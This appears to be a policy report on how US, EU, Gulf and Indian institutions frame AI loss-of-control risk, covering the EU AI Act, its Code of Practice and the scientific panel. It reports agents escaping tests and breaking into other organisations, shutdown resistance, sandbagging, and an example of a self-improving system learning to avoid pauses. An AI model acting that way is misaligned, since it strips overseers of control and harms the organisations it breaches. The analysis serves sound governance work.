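Critics of the national-security framing argue persuasively that it rules out slowing down as a remedy, because if AI is a race, slowing down for any reason means losing. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about the Trump administration, which can oppose any slowdown of American development as strategically dangerous. Under this framing, evidence that a model disobeys can justify fixing it quickly but not delaying development.

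The framing also affects what scientists measure. Tests for hacking and weapons show what a model can do, but loss of control also depends on what the model tends to do unprompted. Secrecy adds to the problem. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes CAISSI as a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. CAISSI issued its draft on uplift two weeks later, so it still publishes guidance on how to test models, but that guidance can't replace the test results.

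Defenders of the framing can reply that a model's abilities limit the harm it can do by disobeying. A model that cannot find security flaws cannot use them to escape, so a hacking test gives a rough upper limit on that harm. The OpenAI models escaped in July because they were good at hacking, the ability the government now wants to measure. The reply is weaker if models hide their abilities in tests, because the tests would then underestimate the harm the models could cause.

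They can also point to money and access. The National Security Agency has skilled staff and can see classified information about foreign attacks. It helped write guidance on agents that ignore their operators, but it is hard to imagine it putting its name to guidance on human extinction. DARPA can pay for research on controlling AI because generals want reliable machines. A president who considers extinction a hoax has no reason to stop either agency's work.

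The reply is convincing for the active version of loss of control, in which an agent breaks a rule and leaves traces that a security team can find, but it does not help with the passive version. If the Pentagon gives AI more and more decisions because China is doing the same, nobody breaks into a system or compromises a limit, and no incident occurs under the October definition. The race with China drives funding for the testing, but it is also the main reason to hand over those decisions.

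## How do EU institutions and their advisers describe the risk?

EU institutions usually describe extreme AI risk as a form of "systemic risk", a legal category that also covers discrimination, disinformation and major accidents. Officials can therefore regulate AI that escapes human control without first deciding whether it could end humanity. A company that offers a very capable model in the EU has to assess and reduce such risks, whatever its staff think of them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't.

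The Commission appointed most of the advisers who worked out what this category covers. Some of them are well known for warning about loss of control, so readers can't reliably judge from the dry language of EU texts how worried the writers are.

### How extreme risk became "systemic risk"

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Recital 110 explains what systemic risk means for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties by themselves.

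*Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model might pursue something its makers did not want. The recital also lists risks from models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" and from models that train other models, according to the European Commission's official copy, *Recital 110*. Training other models comes close to recursive self-improvement, though the recital does not predict an intelligence explosion.

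Most of the list covers more ordinary risks, including harmful bias, threats to privacy and the spread of false content. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* also lists "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects on public health, critical sectors and democratic processes. "Reasonably foreseeable" is a lower standard than the "demonstrable risks" in the American centre's mandate, because a developer can foresee a loss of control that nobody has yet demonstrated.

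Under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a model counts as a systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the EU market. Since capability is hard to measure in advance, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need almost 800 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would need about 29 days.

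Developers have to plan that much computing in advance. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* makes the same point and says a developer should notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. The threshold is therefore easy to administer, but it measures how much computing went into a model, not whether the model obeys. A developer with better methods could also train a dangerous model below the threshold, which is why the Commission can designate further models itself.

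### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, test them adversarially and reduce the risks, but it gives little detail on how. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to provide that detail. Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET called the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers.

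Three chairs and six vice-chairs wrote that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chairs were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. That helps explain why it is so demanding, since a small start-up could hardly carry out the whole procedure.

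A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, although signing is not conclusive proof. Companies that refuse to sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance by other means.

### What a developer must do about loss of control

The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the Code attributes it to causes such as deception, self-replication, self-improvement and power-seeking.

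Because that definition includes the word "reliably", a model that usually accepts shutdown, as o3 did in Palisade's tests, still does not count as under control. The definition also sets no minimum for harm, so a developer cannot dismiss the subject by arguing that extinction is far-fetched.

The table follows the Code's procedure for one model. The examples are invented.

| Step | What the developer does | Example |
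|---|---|---|
| Write a framework | Set risk tiers, criteria for an acceptable risk, and responsibilities | Define a tier for agents that can copy themselves to outside servers |
| Identify | Include loss of control and write scenarios for it | An agent switches off a monitor to finish its task |
| Analyse | Gather outside evidence, test the model, and model and estimate the risk | Run the scenario several hundred times and count the failures |
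| Decide | Compare the result with the criteria | The agent fails more often than the criteria allow |
| Reduce | Add safeguards, then start again from identification | Remove the agent's access to monitoring software |
| Report | Send the AI Office a report before release, and report serious incidents afterwards | Explain the failures and the new safeguards |

At a minimum, the developer must complete the full procedure before it releases a model. It also runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, triggered, for example, by the amount of computing power used so far. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest risk tier that any of them has reached. If capabilities were rising quickly, the estimated time should get shorter with each new estimate. The AI Office would see these estimates because signatories must give it the unredacted framework.

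According to the law firm BCLP, a company has two days to report that its model has caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Those deadlines work well when an agent breaks into a company, since the victim will probably notice, but an agent that quietly copies itself might not trigger either one.

The weakest part of the procedure is that developers set their own criteria. Suppose a company decides that a model may resist shutdown in no more than 1 per cent of cases, and tests it 100 times. A model that resists in 2 per cent of cases would still have about a 13 per cent chance of passing every test (0.98¹⁰⁰). With 300 tests, the chance would fall to about 0.2 per cent. A company could therefore make a model look safer by testing it less, and the AI Office would need staff who notice this.

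The Code handles missing evidence better than the Chinese and American approaches. Its preamble invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and calls for signatories to extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption. CAICT, the Chinese ministry think tank, gave loss of control a lower priority because the technology was immature, whereas under the Code immaturity is a reason to look ahead. The Code also calls for justified estimates and proportionate measures, which limits how far a developer has to go even if, as a sceptic could argue, extrapolation can justify almost any fear.

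### The Joint Research Centre measures models

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, has focused on measurement. In October 2025 it released six outside studies on how to classify general-purpose models and assess their computing power, capabilities and risks (European Commission, 2025). *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), one of the six, covers standard sets of safety tests. It carries a disclaimer separating it from the Commission's own position, so it shows that officials wanted to hear about these methods but not that they have accepted them.

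The centre also proposed counting a model's users. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* explains that widespread use could let a model influence society on a large scale. Counting users measures exposure to ordinary harms much better than it measures the risk of losing control of a model. It is a sensible way to find a chatbot whose bad medical advice reaches 50 million people, but it would miss an unreleased model that 200 engineers use inside a laboratory. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model.

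### The scientific panel

The AI Office gets its most direct advice on loss of control from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity for two years, and most work in academia. They may not take instructions from anyone and must publish their interests, so they are state-affiliated only in that a public body chose them and gave them a role.

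Several members had written about loss of control before they were chosen. The European Commission's list includes Samwald, Bengio and Markus Anderljung, three of the nine people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. It also includes Charlotte Stix, who with colleagues had criticised the lack of a shared, usable definition of "loss of control", a term the Code relies on. The members elected as chair Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher who has long studied extreme risks.

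The same three people helped to define the risk and now advise on whether companies have dealt with it, so a critic could say with some justification that the Commission picked people who were already worried and will now hear its own assumptions repeated. But the panel also plans work on manipulation and on how AI affects society, and it can't limit itself to one subject unless its other members agree.

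On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped control, whether people can still monitor advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, which few official bodies had put on an agenda by name. Members then supplied questions for the AI Office to send to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed.

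That account calls the events "loss-of-control incidents", so in the Commission's view loss of control has already happened. The same events would probably not meet the stricter definition in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), members can send one if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if everyone takes part, and allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes. With the backing of a third of its members (20 people), the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse.

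There is no public sign that the panel has used the alert. The Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November mentions questions, briefings and plans for future work, but no alert. The Commission was already questioning both companies, so an alert would have directed it to a matter it was already examining. The lack of one may therefore have little to do with how seriously members take the incidents. An alert would matter more if officials were reluctant to act, or if members learned of a danger that the AI Office had missed.

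Advisers with a broader remit have become more outspoken too. On 16 November 2026 the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group published the Ethics Advice Mechanism's joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, which argues that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. The advisers would let low-risk uses spread faster but want stronger testing and oversight wherever AI is highly autonomous or its deployment is hard to reverse. They also want Europe to evaluate models independently of the companies and foreign powers that build them. The abstract mentions neither extinction nor an intelligence explosion, but its concern about deployments that are hard to reverse overlaps substantially with those risks.

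### France and the other member states

National governments have disagreed about this subject since before the Act was passed. In November 2023, during negotiations over the text, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of the most general models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The three governments feared that binding rules would hold back European companies such as Mistral in Paris. The final Act kept the codes but backed them with legal duties.

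The French government's AI commission took a similar view in March 2024. It warned against excessive pessimism and optimism, played down the danger of extinction, and concentrated on investment, training and access to computing power. Its members included Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of extinction warnings. A commission with different members might well have given extinction more space.

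Anne Bouverot chaired the commission with the economist Philippe Aghion and then became President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the February 2025 summit in Paris. She too played down the risk of extinction. The French hosts called the event a summit on AI "action", a change from the first summit in the series, in Britain, which had been about AI "safety". Bengio and others pressed to keep extreme risks on the agenda, and the *International AI Safety Report* prepared for the summit discussed loss of control at length.

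France nevertheless created an evaluation institute, INESIA, just before the summit. It coordinates existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, and its brief includes systemic risks to national security. That wording combines the EU's legal category of systemic risk with something like the American focus on security. The brief allows INESIA to study agents that disobey, but does not commit France to treating extinction as a serious prospect.

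Finland and Norway, which is outside the EU, are leading a plan for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the plan and the EU supports it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risk, so it may give such plans more attention than a neutral observer would.

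The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has been more willing than France to discuss the worst case. In a 2023 speech to the European Parliament, she quoted researchers who wanted reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. In September 2026 she called for slower, more measured development of the most advanced models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Her speeches use stronger language than recital 110 of the AI Act, the law her officials enforce, which does not mention extinction.

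### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its availability, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Commission first used the powers within weeks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told reporters that it had demanded information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In the same month she warned publicly about AI escaping human control (Anadolu Agency, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*, 2026). By 11 September a Commission spokesman had said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen,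 *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

The first real test concerns incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model broke into three other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that officials also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

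No fine has followed so far. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December 2026, and that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

The companies may have a good legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers have therefore questioned whether the Act applies, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as the central question in the case. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

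The Code supports the Commission's reading, because signatories accept that they should manage risks during development, both before and after release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the underlying law. The Commission's case is probably stronger where a company was testing a model it already sold, since the company must keep assessing that model, and weaker where the model had never been released.

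The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI, such as software that helps to decide who gets a job or a loan. Some organisations that use these systems now have until 2 December 2027 to start assessing the effects on fundamental rights, sixteen months later than the original Act required. The omnibus did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models. The EU's rules on runaway agents therefore took effect before many of its rules on discrimination in hiring, even though the Act is known as a law about ordinary harms.

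### Does the category hide the worst risks?

When self-replicating AI and biased content are in the same category, a company with limited staff will be tempted to focus on the harms it can count, because those are the easiest to document. The category also gives little indication of which risks matter most. A developer that does excellent work on disinformation and mediocre work on loss of control could submit an impressive file, though a failure to prevent loss of control could be far worse and impossible to repair.

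Fines have the same flaw, because the 3 per cent ceiling applies both to a badly documented copyright policy and to an agent that nobody can switch off. A fine of €900 million might deter carelessness about copyright policy, but it is tiny compared with the damage such an agent could do.

Defenders of the category can point out that a court would struggle to rule on a risk of "extinction", because nobody can prove its probability and a company could contest every estimate for years. A judge can, however, establish whether a company wrote scenarios for loss of control, ran the tests it promised and reported an incident within five days. A regulator can enforce these duties before a catastrophe, even if the regulator, the company and the judge disagree about superintelligence. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) gives the EU's own version of this defence, that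 the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of heavy penalties.

The Code also restores some of the distinctions between risks. It lists loss of control separately, so a signatory cannot make up for ignoring it by doing more about bias. This duty has practical effects. OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer the AI Office's information requests of autumn 2026, whereas American guidance on the same kind of incident is voluntary and China's framework is soft law.

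The most demanding duties, however, depend on what companies declare about themselves, as campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They want the EU to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) also found legal experts who doubted how far the Commission's powers extend.

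The research exemption is the most serious gap for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion. A model that helps build its successor would do so inside a laboratory, perhaps for several generations before the company released anything. If courts interpret the exemption broadly, the EU's duties would not fully apply until that process had led to a product for sale.

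## How do state-backed institutes in the Gulf describe the risk?

The two best-known AI scientists at state-backed universities in the Gulf both think warnings about human extinction are mistaken, but for nearly opposite reasons. Eric Xing, in Abu Dhabi, doubts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence at all. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in Saudi Arabia, has wanted to build a superintelligence since his teens and expects it to leave people alone. Gulf officials talk less about extinction than about who will have access to AI, what it will do for their economies and how to govern its uses.

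### Eric Xing: too many leaps

Eric Xing is president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which the United Arab Emirates set up under its national AI strategy. Goldman (2025), in *What Eric Xing's Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase*, describes the university as public and state-funded. Xing was a professor at Carnegie Mellon before he moved to MBZUAI, and he was still its president in June 2026, according to Business Today Middle East's *Professor Eric Xing, President, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI)* (2026).

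Xing made his fullest case against alarm in November 2023, days after the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain. In *The RenAIssance*, Xing (2023) accuses "AI doomers" of relying on a series of leaps in which chatbots become AGI, AGI becomes a conscious superintelligence that can reproduce, and the superintelligence turns against humanity. He thinks the scientific advances this would require are probably impossible. He compares the argument to watching a new bicycle get faster, first with faster pedaling and then with a motor and lighter materials, and concluding that it will eventually fly.

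The bicycle comparison is a fair criticism of anyone who simply extends a growth curve. But we know why a bicycle doesn't fly, and nobody has found a similar reason why AI must stop short of human ability. Xing mentions physical laws, energy and the limits of each technical approach, which show that growth will stop somewhere, but AI could still become dangerous before it does.

Xing is right that a chain of uncertain steps is less likely than any single step. But if three leaps each had an even chance, all three would happen 12.5 per cent of the time, which is alarmingly high for human extinction. To show that the risk is negligible, Xing would have to show that at least one leap is close to impossible. He could not rely on consciousness for that, because Fang Binxing's argument about agents that resist their operators does not require AI to be conscious.

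Xing's best argument is that AI is software and has to pass many human and institutional checkpoints before it can do physical harm. He made it at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in a discussion reported in MBZUAI's *Eric Xing explores the ‘next phase of intelligence’ at Davos* (2026). He pointed out that anyone can read about how a nuclear bomb works, but building one takes materials and laboratories. RAND's study of extinction partly supports him. Its researchers also concluded that an AI would need control of physical systems and help from people, but they could not rule extinction out.

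But AI can cause many harms without acting outside a computer. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said on the same panel that fairly simple AI systems had already reshaped society through financial markets and social media. Six months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, getting past the kind of checkpoint that software is best at attacking.

Xing also told the panel that AI systems are fragile, because removing one machine from a cluster can crash the whole system. This fragility is a good reason to doubt that a model could easily run a huge computing job against its owner's wishes, but it is less reassuring about a model that has already copied itself elsewhere and no longer depends on the original cluster.

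Xing places today's models on the lowest of four levels of intelligence, "book knowledge", below physical, social and "philosophical" intelligence. He expects signs of identity and agency only at the last level, where models become curious and look for knowledge unasked, and he says "we are very far from there". In a blog post quoted on the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos, Yoshua Bengio, who was also on the panel, wrote that frontier models already show deception, hacking and self-preservation. Both could be right, since Xing is talking about something like a self and Bengio about behaviour, which would be the main concern for a company whose servers an agent had just broken into.

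In his 2023 essay, Xing also claimed that the proposed regulation was designed to undermine open-source developers and protect the profits of large technology companies. Compliance costs a start-up proportionally more than a large company, but rules can exempt small developers, and Europe's drafters expected their safety chapter to cover only a handful of companies. Xing also argued, correctly, that closing a model doesn't stop people misusing it. But a company can suspend a closed model after an incident, while nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

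### Jürgen Schmidhuber: superintelligence has better things to do

Schmidhuber is a professor at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), where he co-chairs the centre for generative AI. According to his university profile, *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, his long-term ambition is to build a self-improving AI that surpasses human intelligence, and then step back.

Schmidhuber (2026) takes recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people who warn about it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, he says he published the first concrete algorithms for it in his diploma thesis, and that self-improvement in software has now become practical. He thinks the full version also requires hardware that improves itself in the physical world. If he is right, an intelligence explosion could be slower than one in software alone, because building a chip factory takes years.

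His "true" version starts with a learning algorithm that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that does the rewriting. A surrounding framework keeps only the "useful" changes. In a design he began developing in 1994, useful changes are those that keep raising the reward the system receives per unit of time.

That test doesn't measure whether people can still stop the system. Suppose an agent earns 10 points an hour while it runs, but its operators pause it for 2 hours in every 10, so it averages 8 points an hour. If a change helped it avoid every pause, the average would rise to 10, and the framework would keep the change unless the designers had also penalized avoiding pauses. This would matter in a system that could get around an off switch, but Schmidhuber's early systems were far too weak to do that.

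Schmidhuber expects something very like the singularity. In a November 2024 talk, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, he predicted that AIs would spread through the solar system and then the galaxy in a way that humans "won't be able to follow". In a quotation collected by organism.earth, he compares the present change with the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago.

In a January 2025 interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), Schmidhuber dismissed the idea of a conflict between humans and AI. According to Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, he argued that superintelligent AI scientists would be fascinated by their own origins and would want to protect life, but would mostly be interested in each other and in space. He made a simpler version of the argument in a 2017 interview with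 the consultancy BCG, saying that people are smarter than ants but do not set out to kill them all.

But people destroy anthills whenever they build a road, without any ill will towards ants. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of AI, makes a similar argument. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises his view that AI systems will naturally acquire the subgoals of gaining power and preserving themselves, and could come to see humans as obstacles. Schmidhuber can answer that space has far more energy and materials than Earth, but an AI would have to start here, with factories and power stations that people also need. The danger would therefore be greatest before it left.

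Fascination is not much protection either. Biologists are fascinated by fruit flies and kill them in enormous numbers.

Even if Schmidhuber is right that AI would spare humanity, people in the future he forecasts would have no say over its most important events. That would not reassure researchers who consider it an existential catastrophe for humanity to be permanently marginalized. He disagrees with them partly about values, because he expects much the same loss of human authority but does not treat it as a reason to stop.

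The difference became public in September 2026, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI hired Schmidhuber as chief scientific adviser, alongside his existing posts, to help guide a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) describes the laboratory's ultimate aim as a "compounding cycle of scientific discovery" that improves machine intelligence. Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026) reports that, four days later, Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion and urged governments to act.

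### Do the recruited scientists speak for the state?

Schmidhuber probably does not speak for Saudi Arabia on this subject. He compared people to ants in 2017, about four years before he joined KAUST, so his views predate the appointment. According to Arab News' *Who's Who*, Tony Chan, then the university's president, said the appointment reflected Saudi Arabia's commitment to critical AI technology. Chan was endorsing Schmidhuber's field rather than his opinion on extinction. Schmidhuber also directs a Swiss laboratory and advises several governments.

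Xing is closer to his government. A minister, Sultan Al Jaber, chaired the university's board when it appointed him (Mansoor, 2020, *Abu Dhabi’s AI university appoints academic Eric Xing as president*). Xing also speaks openly about national strategy. In MBZUAI's *Q&A with Eric Xing* (2024), he described the UAE's approach as creating a "neutral, safe platform" for AI development. A year later he told Goldman that the country was a "strong island" of American alignment in the Middle East. Both descriptions concern the UAE's place in the world, though neutrality and American alignment are somewhat at odds.

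GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister* reports that in January 2024 the minister, Omar Al Olama, named AI, climate change and pandemics as three big challenges facing humanity. By contrast, Xing had argued two months earlier that climate change and pandemics were the real dangers, and that they showed how exaggerated the fear of AI was.

### The UAE: rules for uses, and fear of "tyranny"

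Al Olama has held the AI portfolio since 2017, so his statements carry more official weight than Xing's. He has sounded alarmed at some times and relaxed at others. In October 2023 he warned that a "big catastrophe" loomed if regulation took too long, according to a headline in The National (2023). The next month he told Al-Monitor (2023) that regulating everything with the word AI in it was a "non-starter". Hetzner (2023) reports that he also compared overregulation to calligraphers' opposition to printing, which he said had delayed the technology in the Middle East by almost two centuries.

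These positions are compatible if he wants narrow rules soon and doesn't ever want broad ones. At a Dubai event he said, "You cannot govern AI", and proposed governing its use cases, according to Dubai Future Foundation's *Forward-thinking governments are best positioned to lead the development of AI applications*. A regulator can govern use cases such as diagnosing patients or screening job applicants. This approach works poorly for a model that escapes during a test, because nobody has put it to use yet. The European Code of Practice handles such cases better because its duties apply to the model.

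Al Olama came closest to describing loss of control in October 2024. *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns* (Alomar, 2024) reports his warning that governments must set boundaries for AI or risk losing control of the technology. The phrase is as ambiguous as the Chinese *shikong*, because a government can lose control of a technology to criminals or foreign companies as well as to the technology itself.

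By July 2026 the UAE's AI minister was describing a political danger. The National (2026) reports that he told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that AI must be open to "the many" if the world was to avoid tyranny, and that he called for infrastructure in every region and an independent judiciary. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'* presents this as a warning against concentrated technological power. Bengio had also raised concentration of power at Davos, so the minister shares at least one worry with researchers who fear extinction.

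He proposes spreading powerful computers across many countries so that no single company or government can monopolise AI. This could worsen another risk that worries them, a runaway system, because more people in more places would have to be able to shut it down.

### Saudi Arabia: governing AGI while planning to build it

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) both regulates and promotes AI. A cabinet resolution made it the country's main authority on AI, so its publications are better evidence of the Saudi position than Schmidhuber's statements.

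SDAIA has published a study of how to govern AGI, which it defines as AI able to perform intellectual tasks at a human level, according to Leaders MENA. The study describes the world as entering a crucial phase as AGI emerges. Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Study Discloses Revolution of Artificial General Intelligence* reports that the study identifies significant opportunities in automation, economic growth and scientific discovery, and reviews efforts to regulate AGI around the world. These press accounts are thin evidence. They show that a Saudi authority treats AGI as a subject for policy, but not how it ranks loss of control against misuse or unemployment.

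*AGI by 2050 tops Saudi R&D goals*, published by Middle East AI News, reports that another Saudi body, the Research, Development and Innovation Authority, has made building AGI by 2050 a national goal. A country can consistently aim both to build AGI and to govern it. But if AGI is already emerging, according to SDAIA's study, rules that wait until Saudi Arabia builds its own would come decades late.

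SDAIA's practical guidance is about ordinary risk management. In April 2026 it published a national framework for finding, assessing, treating and monitoring AI risks, which the law firm Gowling WLG calls the first of its kind in Saudi Arabia. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia launches national AI risk framework* lists four phases, seven categories of risk, and principles that include transparency, accountability and privacy. The framework's legal status is less clear, because the US International Trade Administration calls it a draft in *National AI Risk Management Framework Released*. Continuous monitoring could catch a disobedient AI agent if the organisation checks for disobedience as well as leaked data.

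SDAIA has mostly encouraged the adoption of AI agents. Its August 2025 report lists reasoning, learning and taking action among their core capabilities and sets out a road map for introducing agents faster, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Highlights Dimensions, Developments, Global Landscape of Agentic AI*. Nine months later, China's guidelines on agents required developers to get better at intervening and blocking improper behaviour.

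Saudi diplomats prefer to discuss AI in terms of ethics. On 15 September 2026, the day after China published its framework on recursive self-improvement, Saudi Arabia and UNESCO jointly called for cooperation on AI ethics at a forum in Riyadh. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026) reports that more than 60 ministers and international representatives attended. SDAIA has also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers loss of control at length.

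### Qatar and the technical institutes

The evidence from Qatar is the thinnest. According to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Qatar launched a Global Alliance for AI Ethics at the same Geneva meeting where Al Olama spoke. The name is closer to Saudi Arabia's diplomatic language than to Al Olama's talk of tyranny, but it reveals little about which risks Qatar has in mind, because "ethics" can cover anything from biased hiring to human extinction.

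The Qatar Computing Research Institute at Hamad Bin Khalifa University and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute both build language models. That work is not evidence of what their researchers think about extinction, and there is no survey of Gulf researchers on the question.

### Does investment explain the optimism?

The Gulf states have a lot of money at stake. The UAE's state-backed company G42 builds computing infrastructure and seeks American partners such as OpenAI and Oracle. MBZUAI trains and releases its own models, and in February 2026 it announced that it would help G42 and the chipmaker Cerebras install a supercomputer in India. Strict limits on advanced AI would threaten those plans, and limits on open models would directly affect MBZUAI, Xing's university.

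But having an interest in a conclusion does not prove that someone reached it for that reason. Yann LeCun reached a similar conclusion about extinction while working for an American company. Scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have even more to lose from a slowdown, signed September's warning about an intelligence explosion.

Investment may have more influence on whom the Gulf states hire. A government that wants to build AGI has good reason to recruit scientists who share that ambition, and scientists who think AGI could kill everyone have good reason to decline. Those who accept could then be sincerely optimistic without being representative of AI researchers in general. Testing this would require finding out whom MBZUAI and KAUST tried to recruit and why some declined.

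## How do India's government advisers describe the risk?

India's government advisers count loss of control among the risks of AI, but the most prominent of them, Balaraman Ravindran, thinks a developing country should not start with the risk of extinction. He led the drafting of the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the electronics and IT ministry (MeitY) released on 5 November 2025. The guidelines recommend human oversight and circuit breakers but no new law. Ravindran called for stricter rules after AI agents broke out of test environments at several companies in summer 2026.

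### Who wrote the Guidelines

Ravindran heads the department of data science and AI at IIT Madras, a public engineering university. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser, and Ravindran sat on the subcommittee that wrote the first draft of the Guidelines. MeitY published that draft in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 comments. In July it appointed a new committee, chaired by Ravindran, to review the comments and write the final text. Eight of the committee's 11 listed members held posts or fellowships at ministries or other government bodies, so the Guidelines are much closer to an official position than a professor's article would be.

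Some of the Guidelines' content came from Ravindran's university, IIT Madras. Its Centre for Responsible AI hosts an earlier paper on voluntary codes by Amlan Mohanty, another committee member. Mohanty suggested that companies publish transparency reports, certify themselves and monitor their peers, and the Guidelines include all three ideas. A month before the Guidelines were released, the centre also published a discussion paper by Raju and Ravindran (2025), *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*. The Guidelines recommend a national database of AI incidents.

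### Loss of control in the list of risks

The committee sorted the risks of AI into six categories. The overview, which a busy official is more likely to read, has a shorter list that leaves out loss of control.

| Risk | Example in the Guidelines | In the short list? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deepfakes, poisoned training data | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Inaccurate data that costs someone a job | Yes |
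| Transparency failures | Use of personal data without consent | Yes |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration, geopolitical instability | Yes |
| Loss of control | Disruption of public order and safety | No |
| National security | Cyberattacks on infrastructure, autonomous weapons | Yes |

The Indian committee used "systemic risk" to mean disruption to the supply of AI, such as a foreign government or a dominant company cutting off India's access. EU officials, by contrast, use the term for harm that a powerful model might do to society, including by escaping control.

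In a short passage, the committee attributed loss of control to AI systems that evolve in ways nobody can fully predict. It wanted people to be able to review and override AI at critical decision points. It recognised that people can't do this when machines act too fast, as in high-speed share trading, and suggested circuit breakers and automatic limits for such cases. Of its six recommendations on reducing risk, only the one on loss of control begins with the word "Require".

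The trading example is practical, but it makes stopping an AI agent look a little too easy. A stock exchange can halt trading because every order goes through its own computers, but an agent that has escaped no longer has to act through its operator's computers.

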